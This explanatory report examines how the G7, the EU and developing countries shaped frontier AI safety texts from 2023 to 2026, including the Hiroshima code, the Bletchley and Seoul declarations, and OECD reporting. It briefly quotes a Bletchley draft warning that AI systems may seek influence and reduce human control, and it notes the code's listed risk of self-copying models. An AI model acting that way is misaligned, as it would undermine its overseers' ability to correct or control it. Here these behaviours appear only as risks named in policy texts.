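# The G7, the EU and developing countries in negotiating frontier AI safety commitments

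## What are international AI safety commitments, and who takes part in writing them?

International AI safety commitments are promises about managing the risks of artificial intelligence that governments or companies make in a joint text. The main ones date from autumn 2023 onwards. On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers. Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on AI risk. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), and the next is due in Geneva in June 2027. Governments publish the lists of signatories but seldom the drafts, so it is much harder to find out who wrote the texts than who signed them.

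### What governments and companies promise

The early texts deal mostly with "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models (those that can perform many different tasks) that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It also includes some specialised systems with capabilities that could cause harm. Because the definition is relative, and models at the frontier in November 2023 have long since fallen behind it, the promises apply to whichever models are most capable at the time, not to a fixed list of products. G7 texts use "advanced AI systems" to mean much the same thing.

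In a declaration, governments set out what they recognise and what they intend to do. At Bletchley, for example, they resolved to identify the risks of frontier AI together and to support an international research network. In a company commitment, developers make promises about their own conduct. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, made at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to present frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits.

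Government and company commitments are only loosely linked. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the leaders "welcome" their own statement on safety science but only "note" the company commitments. Diplomats choose such verbs carefully, and "note" is about the weakest available. It acknowledges the companies' promise without making any government answerable for it. What companies promise also varies. According to a May 2026 account by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, companies at New Delhi offered evidence on how people use AI at work and better testing across languages.

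None of these texts is legally binding, so a government that ignores its promise risks embarrassment but not a court case. A treaty binds states because they agree to be bound, usually by ratifying it, and the four summits' declarations have no clauses on ratification, entry into force or settling disputes. EU officials handled the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts under a special procedure for "non-binding instruments". India's officials made the point even clearer in the New Delhi Declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

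A text without legal force generally needs no vote in a national parliament, and governments can settle it in weeks. It can also lead to firmer commitments later. Velasco and colleagues count the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the Union's AI Act, among the initiatives that built on the summit promises.

### The G7, and the EU's seat in it

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is an informal grouping with no legal status or permanent secretariat (Malay Mail, 2026), so it relies heavily on its presidency, which rotates each year. The presiding government sets the agenda, hosts the summit and pays for the work. According to Global Affairs Canada, the order is France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. Japan held the presidency in 2023, which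 is why the G7's work on AI is named after Hiroshima.

The EU also takes part in the G7, though it is not a state and is not part of that rotation. It takes part because its member states have given it powers they no longer exercise alone, especially over trade, and an agreement among the seven on such matters would be incomplete without it. The Banque de France (2026) dates its involvement to 1977. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* dates its full participation to 1981 and describes it as a "nonenumerated" member, meaning that it takes part but is not counted among the seven. Its representatives are the president of the European Council, where the member states' leaders meet, and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

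France, Germany and Italy can influence a G7 text through both their own delegations and the EU's, while the other 24 member states can do so only through the EU's. Including the EU's and the United Kingdom's, five of the eight G7 delegations are European. The EU also endorses texts at the AI summits alongside some or all of its members. The Bletchley Declaration allows for this in a closing note that defines "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers.

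### "Developing countries" and the terms that overlap with it

The term "developing country" has no single legal definition. Here it means a low- or middle-income state, which covers the lower three of the World Bank's four bands of income per head. "Global South" is more a political label than a statistical one, and usually refers to Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. The South Centre uses it more or less interchangeably with "developing and least developed nations". It also calls the New Delhi AI summit the first of its kind in the Global South, which evidently excludes South Korea, the host of an earlier summit. "Global Majority" is a newer term, common among researchers and campaigners, for the peoples of roughly the same regions, and emphasizes their share of the world's population rather than their income. Some who use it also include people of African, Asian or Latin American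 descent in rich countries.

Several states that matter a great deal in AI fit these categories badly:

- China's income per head is close to the World Bank's line for high-income economies, and its companies build some of the most capable models in the world. At the UN it nevertheless negotiates alongside the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc.
- India is plainly a developing country by income, but it co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one. Few rich countries have had as much opportunity to shape a summit.
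- Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are high-income states that belong to the Group of 77. The South Centre also lists both as members of BRICS, the grouping that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

Velasco and colleagues outlined a possible core group of sixteen participants, chosen partly for their AI capability, that included China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Any claim that developing countries were "represented" at a summit therefore depends partly on whether the person making it counts these states as developing.

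### How a summit text comes about

The host government first decides what the meeting is for and whom to invite. Its officials usually write the first draft and send it to other governments, where sherpas (the personal representatives who prepare summits for presidents and prime ministers) or lower-ranking officials propose changes. The host adds the changes it accepts, and each government then decides whether to endorse the final text.

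Most of the negotiation happens out of public view. The EU leaves the best public record, because the Commission needs the approval of the member states, meeting in the Council of the European Union, before it can endorse a text for the Union. The preparations for the Paris summit are the fullest example. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to take part, and the member states authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. It brought drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, invited written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote closed two days later with every delegation in favour, though Italy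 reserved its position on joining one of the initiatives in the text.

Preparations for the Seoul summit were more rushed than for Bletchley. The Commission showed national officials the drafts on 8 May 2024 and submitted revised versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024) attributes the rush to the organisers telling the Commission only "at a late stage" that they wanted documents signed. For Bletchley, the member states approved both the negotiations and the endorsement in a single vote that ended on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2023).

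These papers show that European governments saw the Seoul and Paris drafts, commented on them and got changes, but not which government asked for which change. They cover only one participant, which was unusually well organised, so they are a poor guide to how much time or influence a smaller delegation had.

Even a "final" version of a statement can change. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated on 7 February, participants reported having worked towards a map of existing AI governance. The text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published on 11 February replaces that sentence with a vaguer one about taking note of discussions in international forums. Somebody secured the change in those four days, but comparing the two versions cannot show who.

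The wording of the New Delhi declaration was settled earlier. The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the published declaration only in minor points of spelling, grammar and layout. At the end of the draft, the organisers had typed "A", "B" and "C" as placeholders for the names of the endorsing countries.

### Four places to be in or out

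A state can take part or miss out at four stages: agenda-setting, invitation, drafting and endorsement. Velasco and colleagues similarly distinguish between attending and observing a summit, contributing to the discussion, and helping to negotiate the text.

The first step is setting the agenda, which the summit's host largely controls. States with no say in it negotiate over questions that others chose. Britain chose the safety of frontier AI, France covered five topics, including the future of work, and India organized its summit around seven themes.

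Next, the host decides whom to invite, and it can invite some countries to only some sessions. Ministers from all the invited countries could attend the first day at Bletchley, but the second day's session on safety testing was for a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies. China, India, Brazil and Kenya are not on that list, although all four had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

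Taking part in drafting means seeing the text while it can still be changed and having enough time and staff to propose amendments. This stage affects the wording most and is the least publicly documented. Endorsement is the last and most visible stage, and a country can take part in the earlier stages without endorsing. Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, but fewer than 60 countries endorsed its statement. The United States and the United Kingdom were among those that attended but declined to endorse it.

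A signature does not prove that a government influenced the text. New Zealand was not at the Bletchley summit and joined the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the other governments had published it. It cannot have changed the wording, but it now counts as an endorser like any other. A delegation can also win changes to a draft and then decline to sign it.

### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

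| Text | Date | Host | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima guiding principles and code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Japan (G7 presidency) | 7 countries and the EU |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 10 countries and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 16 companies |
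| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris Statement | 11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 60 to 73 |
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | India | 88 to 92 |

The Bletchley and Seoul figures count signatories at publication, so the Bletchley row excludes New Zealand, which signed later. Counts for Paris differ mainly in which kinds of signatory they include. The Canadian prime minister's office listed 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries because it adds UN bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and a company. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency said on the day that more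 countries could still join, so late signatures may explain smaller discrepancies.

The number of countries endorsing the New Delhi summit declaration rose as more joined. India's IT minister first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90, with Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala added. Both lists also include the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The South Centre's figure of "92 countries" counts those two organisations as countries.

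Comparisons between summits also need care, because signatory counts can come from different kinds of meeting. Ministers' meetings produced both the Bletchley text, which had 29 signatories, and a Seoul statement, which had 28 endorsers. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS, instead compares Bletchley's 29 with the 11 signatories from the leaders' meeting at Seoul, which makes participation appear to have fallen sharply.

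## How did the G7 and the EU write the Hiroshima code of conduct?

The G7 governments and the EU negotiated the Hiroshima code among themselves. In it, they ask developers of the most advanced AI systems to follow eleven practices, from testing models before release to labelling what the models produce. Japan has since recruited dozens of other countries to support the code.

### From the Hiroshima summit to 30 October 2023

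Japan hosted the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The leaders told their ministers to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) through a working group by the end of the year, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), a short German news item. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does research and sets standards, supplied a background analysis of the opportunities and risks. The ministers issued a progress statement on 7 September, which the G7 leaders cited when they welcomed the finished code (G7, 2023).

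Outsiders had little time to comment. In mid-October the European Commission ran a one-week survey on the draft guiding principles, a shorter text that the code builds on. The G7 published the final versions about ten days after the survey closed.

Almost nothing about the bargaining is public. Table.Media learned "from government circles" that the governments reached agreement while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was in Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the United States. The timing fits a negotiation in which the last unresolved points were between Europe and the United States, but it may also be a coincidence.

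The G7 published the code on 30 October, the day President Biden signed his executive order on AI and two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The ministers had until December, so judging by the dates, the governments probably wanted their text out before the British meeting. On 1 December the ministers endorsed the code as part of a larger package. By then the guiding principles had grown from eleven to twelve. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), only the principle on using AI responsibly, which concerns users as well as developers, has no counterpart in the code.

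### What Japan, the United States and the Commission wanted

The Commission's aims are the easiest to document, because its leaders talked about them. In October Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, told an internet governance forum in Kyoto that a code would be a bridge until regulation was in place, according to a Reuters report that Rappler carried. The EU was in the final months of negotiating its AI Act, and companies would not have to comply until some time after that. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the code as a complement, at international level, to the Act's binding rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that it reflected "EU values" and urged developers to sign it as soon as possible. The Commission evidently saw the code as a way to cover the period before the Act applied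 and to reach countries where the Act would not apply.

The evidence for the United States is less direct. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary promises on safety from leading American AI companies. Inflection AI, one of those companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* on the day of the G7 announcement that the code built on those promises and would make them "operate not just in the US but globally". Several passages of the code do follow the White House text almost word for word, including the request to report on a system's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and much of the list of dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. The American administration had no AI law of its own, so it had good reason to want its voluntary model adopted abroad, and other governments did adopt much of it.

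On regulation, Japan was closer to the United States than to the EU. Reuters grouped it with the countries that preferred a hands-off approach for the sake of economic growth. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that Japanese ministries later wrote the Hiroshima principles directly into their voluntary guidelines for business. As chair, Japan needed a text that all eight delegations could accept, and it has looked after that text since. *AI Diplomacy*, a page from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents the process as the start of Japan's work on international AI governance and lists "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business" as one aim of the wider policy. The page is recent, so it is better evidence of what Japan wants from the process now than of what its negotiators wanted in 2023.

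### The eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* runs to eight pages. In summary, developers should:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse once a system is in use;
3. report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
4. share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments and researchers;
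5. adopt risk management policies and disclose them;
6. protect models and data against theft, including by insiders;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content;
8. give priority to research on safety and on risks to society;
9. give priority to systems that address "the world's greatest challenges";
10. contribute to international technical standards;
11. manage the quality of their data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

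Under Action 1, the most detailed, developers should test their systems "prior to and throughout their deployment and placement on the market", using their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias and threats to democratic values, so the code covers much more than catastrophic risk.

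The requests on transparency and security are also fairly concrete. For every significant new release, developers should publish a report detailing their safety evaluations and red-teaming results. They should keep model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) in a secure environment with limited access. The G7 also asks for watermarks or similar techniques, "where technically feasible", to record where content came from. The record should identify the service or model that made the content, but need not identify the user.

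Action 9 comes closest to addressing the concerns of developing countries. It covers the climate crisis, global health and education, and refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. But it contains no promise of money, computing power or access to models, and leaves companies to choose the problems together with "civil society and community groups". The American companies had already made a similar promise at the White House in July, so Action 9 isn't evidence that developing countries influenced the text.

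The code sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. The closest it comes is a general statement that organisations should not build or release systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The G7 did not define "substantial", nor did it define an advanced system by computing power or by any test of capability. In *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 CSIS paper, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson judged the eleven actions too vague for developers to sign up to or implement without further detail. The Japanese government paid for the paper, which makes this criticism somewhat more credible.

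The code also uses verbs inconsistently. Mostly organisations "should" do things or are "encouraged" to, but in a few places they "commit" to them, which is odd in a text that governments addressed to companies. The drafters most likely borrowed from the White House commitments, which companies had made in their own name, and did not fully adapt the wording.

### The clause on different jurisdictions

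A sentence near the start of the code allows that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions". This probably made agreement possible, because the governments planned to regulate AI differently. The EU was about to pass a law with fines, and the Canadian government had a bill before parliament, while the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom preferred guidance and rules for particular sectors. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024), an article by two lawyers at Arnold & Porter, contrasts the code with these diverging European and American plans and describes it as high-level principles without concrete requirements.

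The clause meant nobody had to give way, because Brussels could turn the actions into legal duties while Washington and Tokyo could leave them as advice. The next sentence of the code also allows both approaches. Companies should follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". A reader who stresses "regulatory" will find Jourová's bridge to regulation in that phrase, but a government with no plans to legislate could stress "governance" instead.

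No participant's account confirms that the drafters wrote the clause for this purpose, so the explanation is inferred from the wording and the governments' known positions. If it is right, the clause allowed the G7 to publish a common text but did not settle whether frontier developers should face binding rules. A company that follows all eleven actions may still be breaking the law in one G7 member and not in another.

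Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more optimistic. They compared the code with the rules and guidelines of the G7 members, found a large overlap in content, and concluded that the code could serve as a common reference for quite different legal systems. But some of the instruments they relied on did not last. In January 2025, Canada's bill lapsed and President Trump revoked the American executive order. The voluntary code is still in place, perhaps because it required little of either government.

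### Influence between the code and the EU's AI Act

European legislators were working on the AI Act while the G7 negotiated the code, so either text could have influenced the other. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, more than two years before the code. The phrase "placement on the market" in actions 1 and 2 of the code may come from the Act. "Placing on the market" is a standard term in EU product law and central to the Act, and an American or Japanese drafter would be less likely to use it. The code's "risk-based approach" also matches the Act, but so many governments used that expression by 2023 that it is weak evidence of influence.

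The evidence that the code influenced the Act is better. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the Act told CSIS that the code had directly inspired some sections. CSIS did not name the members, and its paper needs two corrections. It cites Article 52 of a draft, but in the final Act the computing threshold for the most powerful models is in Article 51 and the provisions on codes of practice are in Article 56. It also expands "GPAI" as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, but in the Act the abbreviation means general-purpose AI.

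The final Act supports the legislators' claim, most clearly in Recital 110. (Recitals explain a law's purpose but impose no duties.) Article 56, the passage that CSIS picked out, requires the EU's AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice, but does not mention the G7. Recital 110 lists the risks that "international approaches" have identified. The first item uses the words of the Bletchley Declaration, and the rest follow action 1 of the Hiroshima code in the same order and nearly the same language. Both lists end with a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". EU negotiators reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, about six weeks after the G7 published the code, so there was time to copy the list.

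Part of that list goes back further, to the voluntary promises that American companies made at the White House in July 2023. Within a year, language from those promises had passed through the G7 code into the recitals of the EU's AI Act. All three texts, for example, refer to lowering the barriers to making weapons.

According to CSIS, some members of the Parliament wanted the G7 to develop the code until companies that followed it would get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they also complied with the EU's codes of practice. That did not happen. Independent experts drafted a separate EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can rely on the EU code, but not the Hiroshima code, to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

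### How companies report to the OECD

The G7 has no secretariat, so in 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to design a system for monitoring voluntary adoption of the code. The OECD paper *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations on the task force for this work, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. All 17 have their headquarters in G7 countries. After a pilot in mid-2024, the OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025.

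Organisations report by answering a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the original questionnaire covered seven areas: risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research, and the advancement of human and global interests. Organisations had to answer every question and report again each year.

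The OECD's rules for that version limited who could report and how far the OECD would check the reports. An organisation had to be in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, or that had adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Indian and Brazilian companies qualified through the partnership. China met none of the three conditions, so its developers could not take part. OECD staff checked that the organisation was eligible, that it had answered all the questions and that its links worked. They did not "assess or verify the substance of submissions", although they could remove an organisation from the list if its answers turned out to be untrue.

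On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) had simplified the questionnaire for small and medium-sized companies and extended it from large model developers to firms that build applications on other companies' models or use those models. Each kind of organisation now focuses on the questions that fit its role. The new version also covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A longer notice from the OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP, the Indian IT company Infosys and a South Korean school.

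Participation has grown slowly. Nineteen organisations published reports in the first batch, in April 2025, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the American research and advocacy group CAIDP, gives a total of 25 by early May 2026. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), an article in a Japanese online newspaper, reports that on 2 October 2026 Japan's communications ministry published a figure of 31 for version 2.0. This figure came a month after the date by which the OECD had encouraged organisations to report, and it was well below the number of pledges. The rise from 25 to 31 is also a poor measure of support among frontier developers, because companies that only use AI now count towards the total.

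The reports at least let the public compare companies' answers to the same questions. The G7's digital ministers still treat them as useful. G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process at their Evian summit in June 2026. In October, however, according to 春夏冬, the French chair's statement on frontier AI listed the reporting framework among existing efforts that members could draw on.

### The Friends Group

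Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024, six months after the G7 published the code. It is a voluntary group of countries that support "the spirit" of the process, so joining is a form of endorsement. Most members had no part in drafting the code.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group began with 48 countries and the EU, most of them OECD members. By October 2025 it had 57 countries and the EU, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Fifteen of the 57 countries (26 per cent) were developing countries by the World Bank's income bands of July 2025: Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Serbia, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. None of these was in the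 low-income band, and only three were African. The EU's 27 member states made up nearly half of the group. China, Brazil and South Africa were not members.

The share of developing countries is growing, though. By the same income bands, they made up only eight of the original 48 countries but seven of the nine that joined over the next year and a half. By August 2026 membership had risen to 69 countries and the EU. The 12 latest arrivals include Peru, a developing country, and Switzerland, which is not one. Developing countries therefore make up between 23 and 38 per cent of the member countries, depending on how many of the other ten arrivals are developing. By comparison, about 60 per cent of the economies that the World Bank classifies are low- or middle-income.

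Members have a limited role in the group. At its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, 34 member countries took part and Brazil attended as an observer, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*. They agreed an action plan of voluntary projects. Thailand would help to run workshops on the OECD's principles and the reporting framework, Egypt and Singapore would help to lead seminars, and the World Bank and Japan would offer courses in AI skills. The plan includes nothing on amending the code (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Two other projects treat the code as a fixed standard for comparing other rules. Singapore and Japan would compare it with the guidelines of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and Thailand planned to "gather Southeast Asian input to align with HAIP" (the Hiroshima AI Process).

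The G7 called the code a "living document" and promised to review it through "ongoing inclusive multistakeholder consultations", which would give the Friends an obvious chance to seek changes. So far the main revision has been to the OECD's questionnaire, and the code's eleven actions have not changed since eight delegations agreed on them in 2023.

Friends Group members also do not get a seat when the G7 discusses frontier AI. On 20 October 2026, the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier models and the protection of young people. They invited Brazil and four Friends Group members (Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea) only to the discussion on young people. At the same meeting, according to 春夏冬, Japan's minister described the Friends Group as a means of sharing the G7's values with the world.

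## Who shaped the wording agreed at Bletchley Park and Seoul?

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and circulated a draft declaration that was stronger in several places than the text that governments agreed on 1 November 2023. Six months later, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. No government has published its negotiating notes from either meeting, so anyone tracing a particular phrase has to rely on one leaked draft, some press reports and comparison with earlier documents.

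### The Bletchley negotiation

The Bletchley Park summit was a personal project of Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and his office set its aims early. Matt Clifford of that office shared the objectives on 10 September 2023, according to *On the UK Summit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The first two were a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and "a forward process for international collaboration". No public document names the officials who drafted the declaration.

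The only earlier version to reach the public is a draft dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of it in a Bloomberg report, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, and said that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. The draft was probably not the first, because the European Commission had already asked for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, and for an approach in line with the EU's own AI legislation, including attention to cyber-attacks and loss of control.

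The final declaration addresses each of these points, but this is weak evidence of European influence because Britain had made a process for collaboration one of its own aims five weeks before the draft, and the draft already covered cybersecurity and loss of control. The EU's member states also had little chance to change the text through the Council, because their only vote closed five days after the target date for final wording.

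China's position is known mainly from a speech at the opening session by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He said that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to a Reuters report carried by BusinessLIVE (2023), and that China was willing to contribute to an international mechanism with global participation. Neither idea is in the declaration, so if Chinese negotiators pressed for them, they failed. Governments instead promised to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer* (Meyer, 2023) reports that some of the Chinese academics at the summit wanted stricter measures than the declaration contained. They were not speaking for their government.

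Britain wanted China to sign the declaration but did not want it at every meeting. Before the summit Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. Accounts conflict on whether China attended the second day. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that it did not, while *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), published by the University of Southampton, reported that Wu attended the closed leaders' meetings. The declaration had come out the day before, so his attendance could not have affected its wording.

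Very little is known about the American position, and no published account quotes an American comment on the draft. The United States used the summit to announce its own AI safety institute, and Vice-President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London on threats to the public and to democracy. Campaigners and trade unions had even less access. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that more than 100 civil society organisations signed a letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" and a closed shop dominated by big technology companies.

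### What changed between the leaked draft and the final text

Setting the published extracts beside the final declaration shows what happened to some sentences in the last two weeks.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|
| AI "must" be human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should" be all of these |
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
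| "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| The "most significant" risks "arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise" from misuse or "unintended issues of control" |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "alignment with human intent" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

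Most of the edits weakened the text. Several of the extracts that Bloomberg and The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) quoted include the word "dangerous", but the final version does not. The biggest loss was the clause about systems that seek influence for themselves, which the negotiators replaced with a phrase about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Governments could sign the new sentence whether they feared that AI systems could seek power or doubted it.

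The final wording kept "catastrophic", though, and "serious" is if anything stronger than "significant". The negotiators also added that these models' capabilities are "hard to predict". Nobody has said publicly who asked for any of these changes. British officials may have made some of them unprompted because they expected objections.

### How far a comparison of texts can go

When two documents share wording, the later drafters probably used the earlier document, or both groups drew on a third. A long or unusual phrase is stronger evidence of this than a word like "trustworthy", which had appeared in dozens of AI policy papers by 2023. Dates can also rule out influence. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI governance in March 2024, after the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have shaped the wording agreed there, although the leaders at Seoul cited it.

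Even an exact match with an earlier text does not show who added the wording. Diplomats often reuse "agreed language", phrases their governments have already accepted elsewhere, because they don't need new instructions from their capitals to do so. The published text would be the same whether a British official copied a sentence from a text negotiated under India's chairmanship to please India, copied it to finish the paragraph quickly, or included it because India demanded it.

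The method also misses failed proposals. If a government spent the whole negotiation getting one sentence removed, the final text would not show it, and only a leaked draft could show that the sentence had existed. The newspapers printed only extracts of the Bletchley draft, so a phrase missing from their reports may still have been in the draft.

### Where the main Bletchley phrases probably came from

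**The definition of frontier AI** very likely came from Britain. Britain chose frontier AI as the summit's subject, the leaked draft used the term, and British papers published before the summit defined it in nearly the same words as the declaration. Britain probably did not invent the definition. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. The wording is similar enough to suggest that Britain brought an industry definition into the declaration, though no official has confirmed it.

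**"Serious, even catastrophic, harm".** There is strong evidence that this phrase came from Britain too, since the draft Britain circulated contained all but one word of it. According to Milligan and Deutsch, Sunak's government was also pressing other countries to accept the word "catastrophic". The Hiroshima code, which the G7 had just finished, lists severe dangers without using that word.

Britain's draft included the words "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" by 16 October, but they were already common in AI policy. The European Commission had promoted "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI since 2019. The OECD's AI principles of that year are also about trustworthy AI, and Japan adopted principles for "human-centric" AI that spring. The phrase therefore shows that the drafters knew the usual vocabulary of rich countries' AI policy, but it is very weak evidence for any one source.

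The Bletchley declaration's wording about a "pro-innovation" approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks" closely follows the declaration that G20 leaders adopted in New Delhi in September 2023, under India's presidency. The British government's AI white paper of March 2023 also had "pro-innovation" in its title. Two other Bletchley passages match the G20 text. The list of concerns that runs from human rights and transparency to privacy and data protection has the same eleven items in the same order. The Bletchley declaration's closing hope that AI can be "harnessed responsibly for good and for all" repeats the heading of the G20's section on AI.

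Three matches of that length can hardly be a coincidence, so the evidence that the drafters used the G20 text is strong, but the evidence about who suggested it is much weaker. Fifteen of the 28 countries at Bletchley, and the EU, belonged to the G20 and had accepted the language less than eight weeks before. They included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and the whole G7. Any of them could have proposed it, and all of them would have found it hard to refuse. Still, some of the declaration's wording came from a negotiation that large developing countries joined as full members and one of them chaired.

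**Capacity building and the development gap.** Governments "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and "address the development gap". This vocabulary is typical of the UN, where developing countries have used it for decades. The wording may have come from them or from China, which launched a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, two days after the date of the leaked draft. The initiative called for help to developing countries in closing gaps in AI and its governance. Bloomberg's account of the draft does not mention development.

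Most likely, one or more developing countries asked for the passage, or Britain included it to win their signatures. There is moderate evidence that it reflects a developing-country concern, but only weak evidence that any particular state was behind it, since India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Brazil had the same interest as China. The passage achieved little, because the governments welcomed approaches that might help but none promised to pay for anything.

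The declaration twice allows for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It also mentions "classifications and categorisations of risk", an approach the EU's AI Act also takes. The Commission had asked for consistency with its legislation, so the EU is a plausible source of that phrase. "National circumstances" is standard in UN climate agreements and suits any government that wants to avoid outside interference. The UK government's published text also refers to "common principles and codes of conduct" without naming the G7's Hiroshima code. Leaving out the G7's name was probably easier with China taking part.

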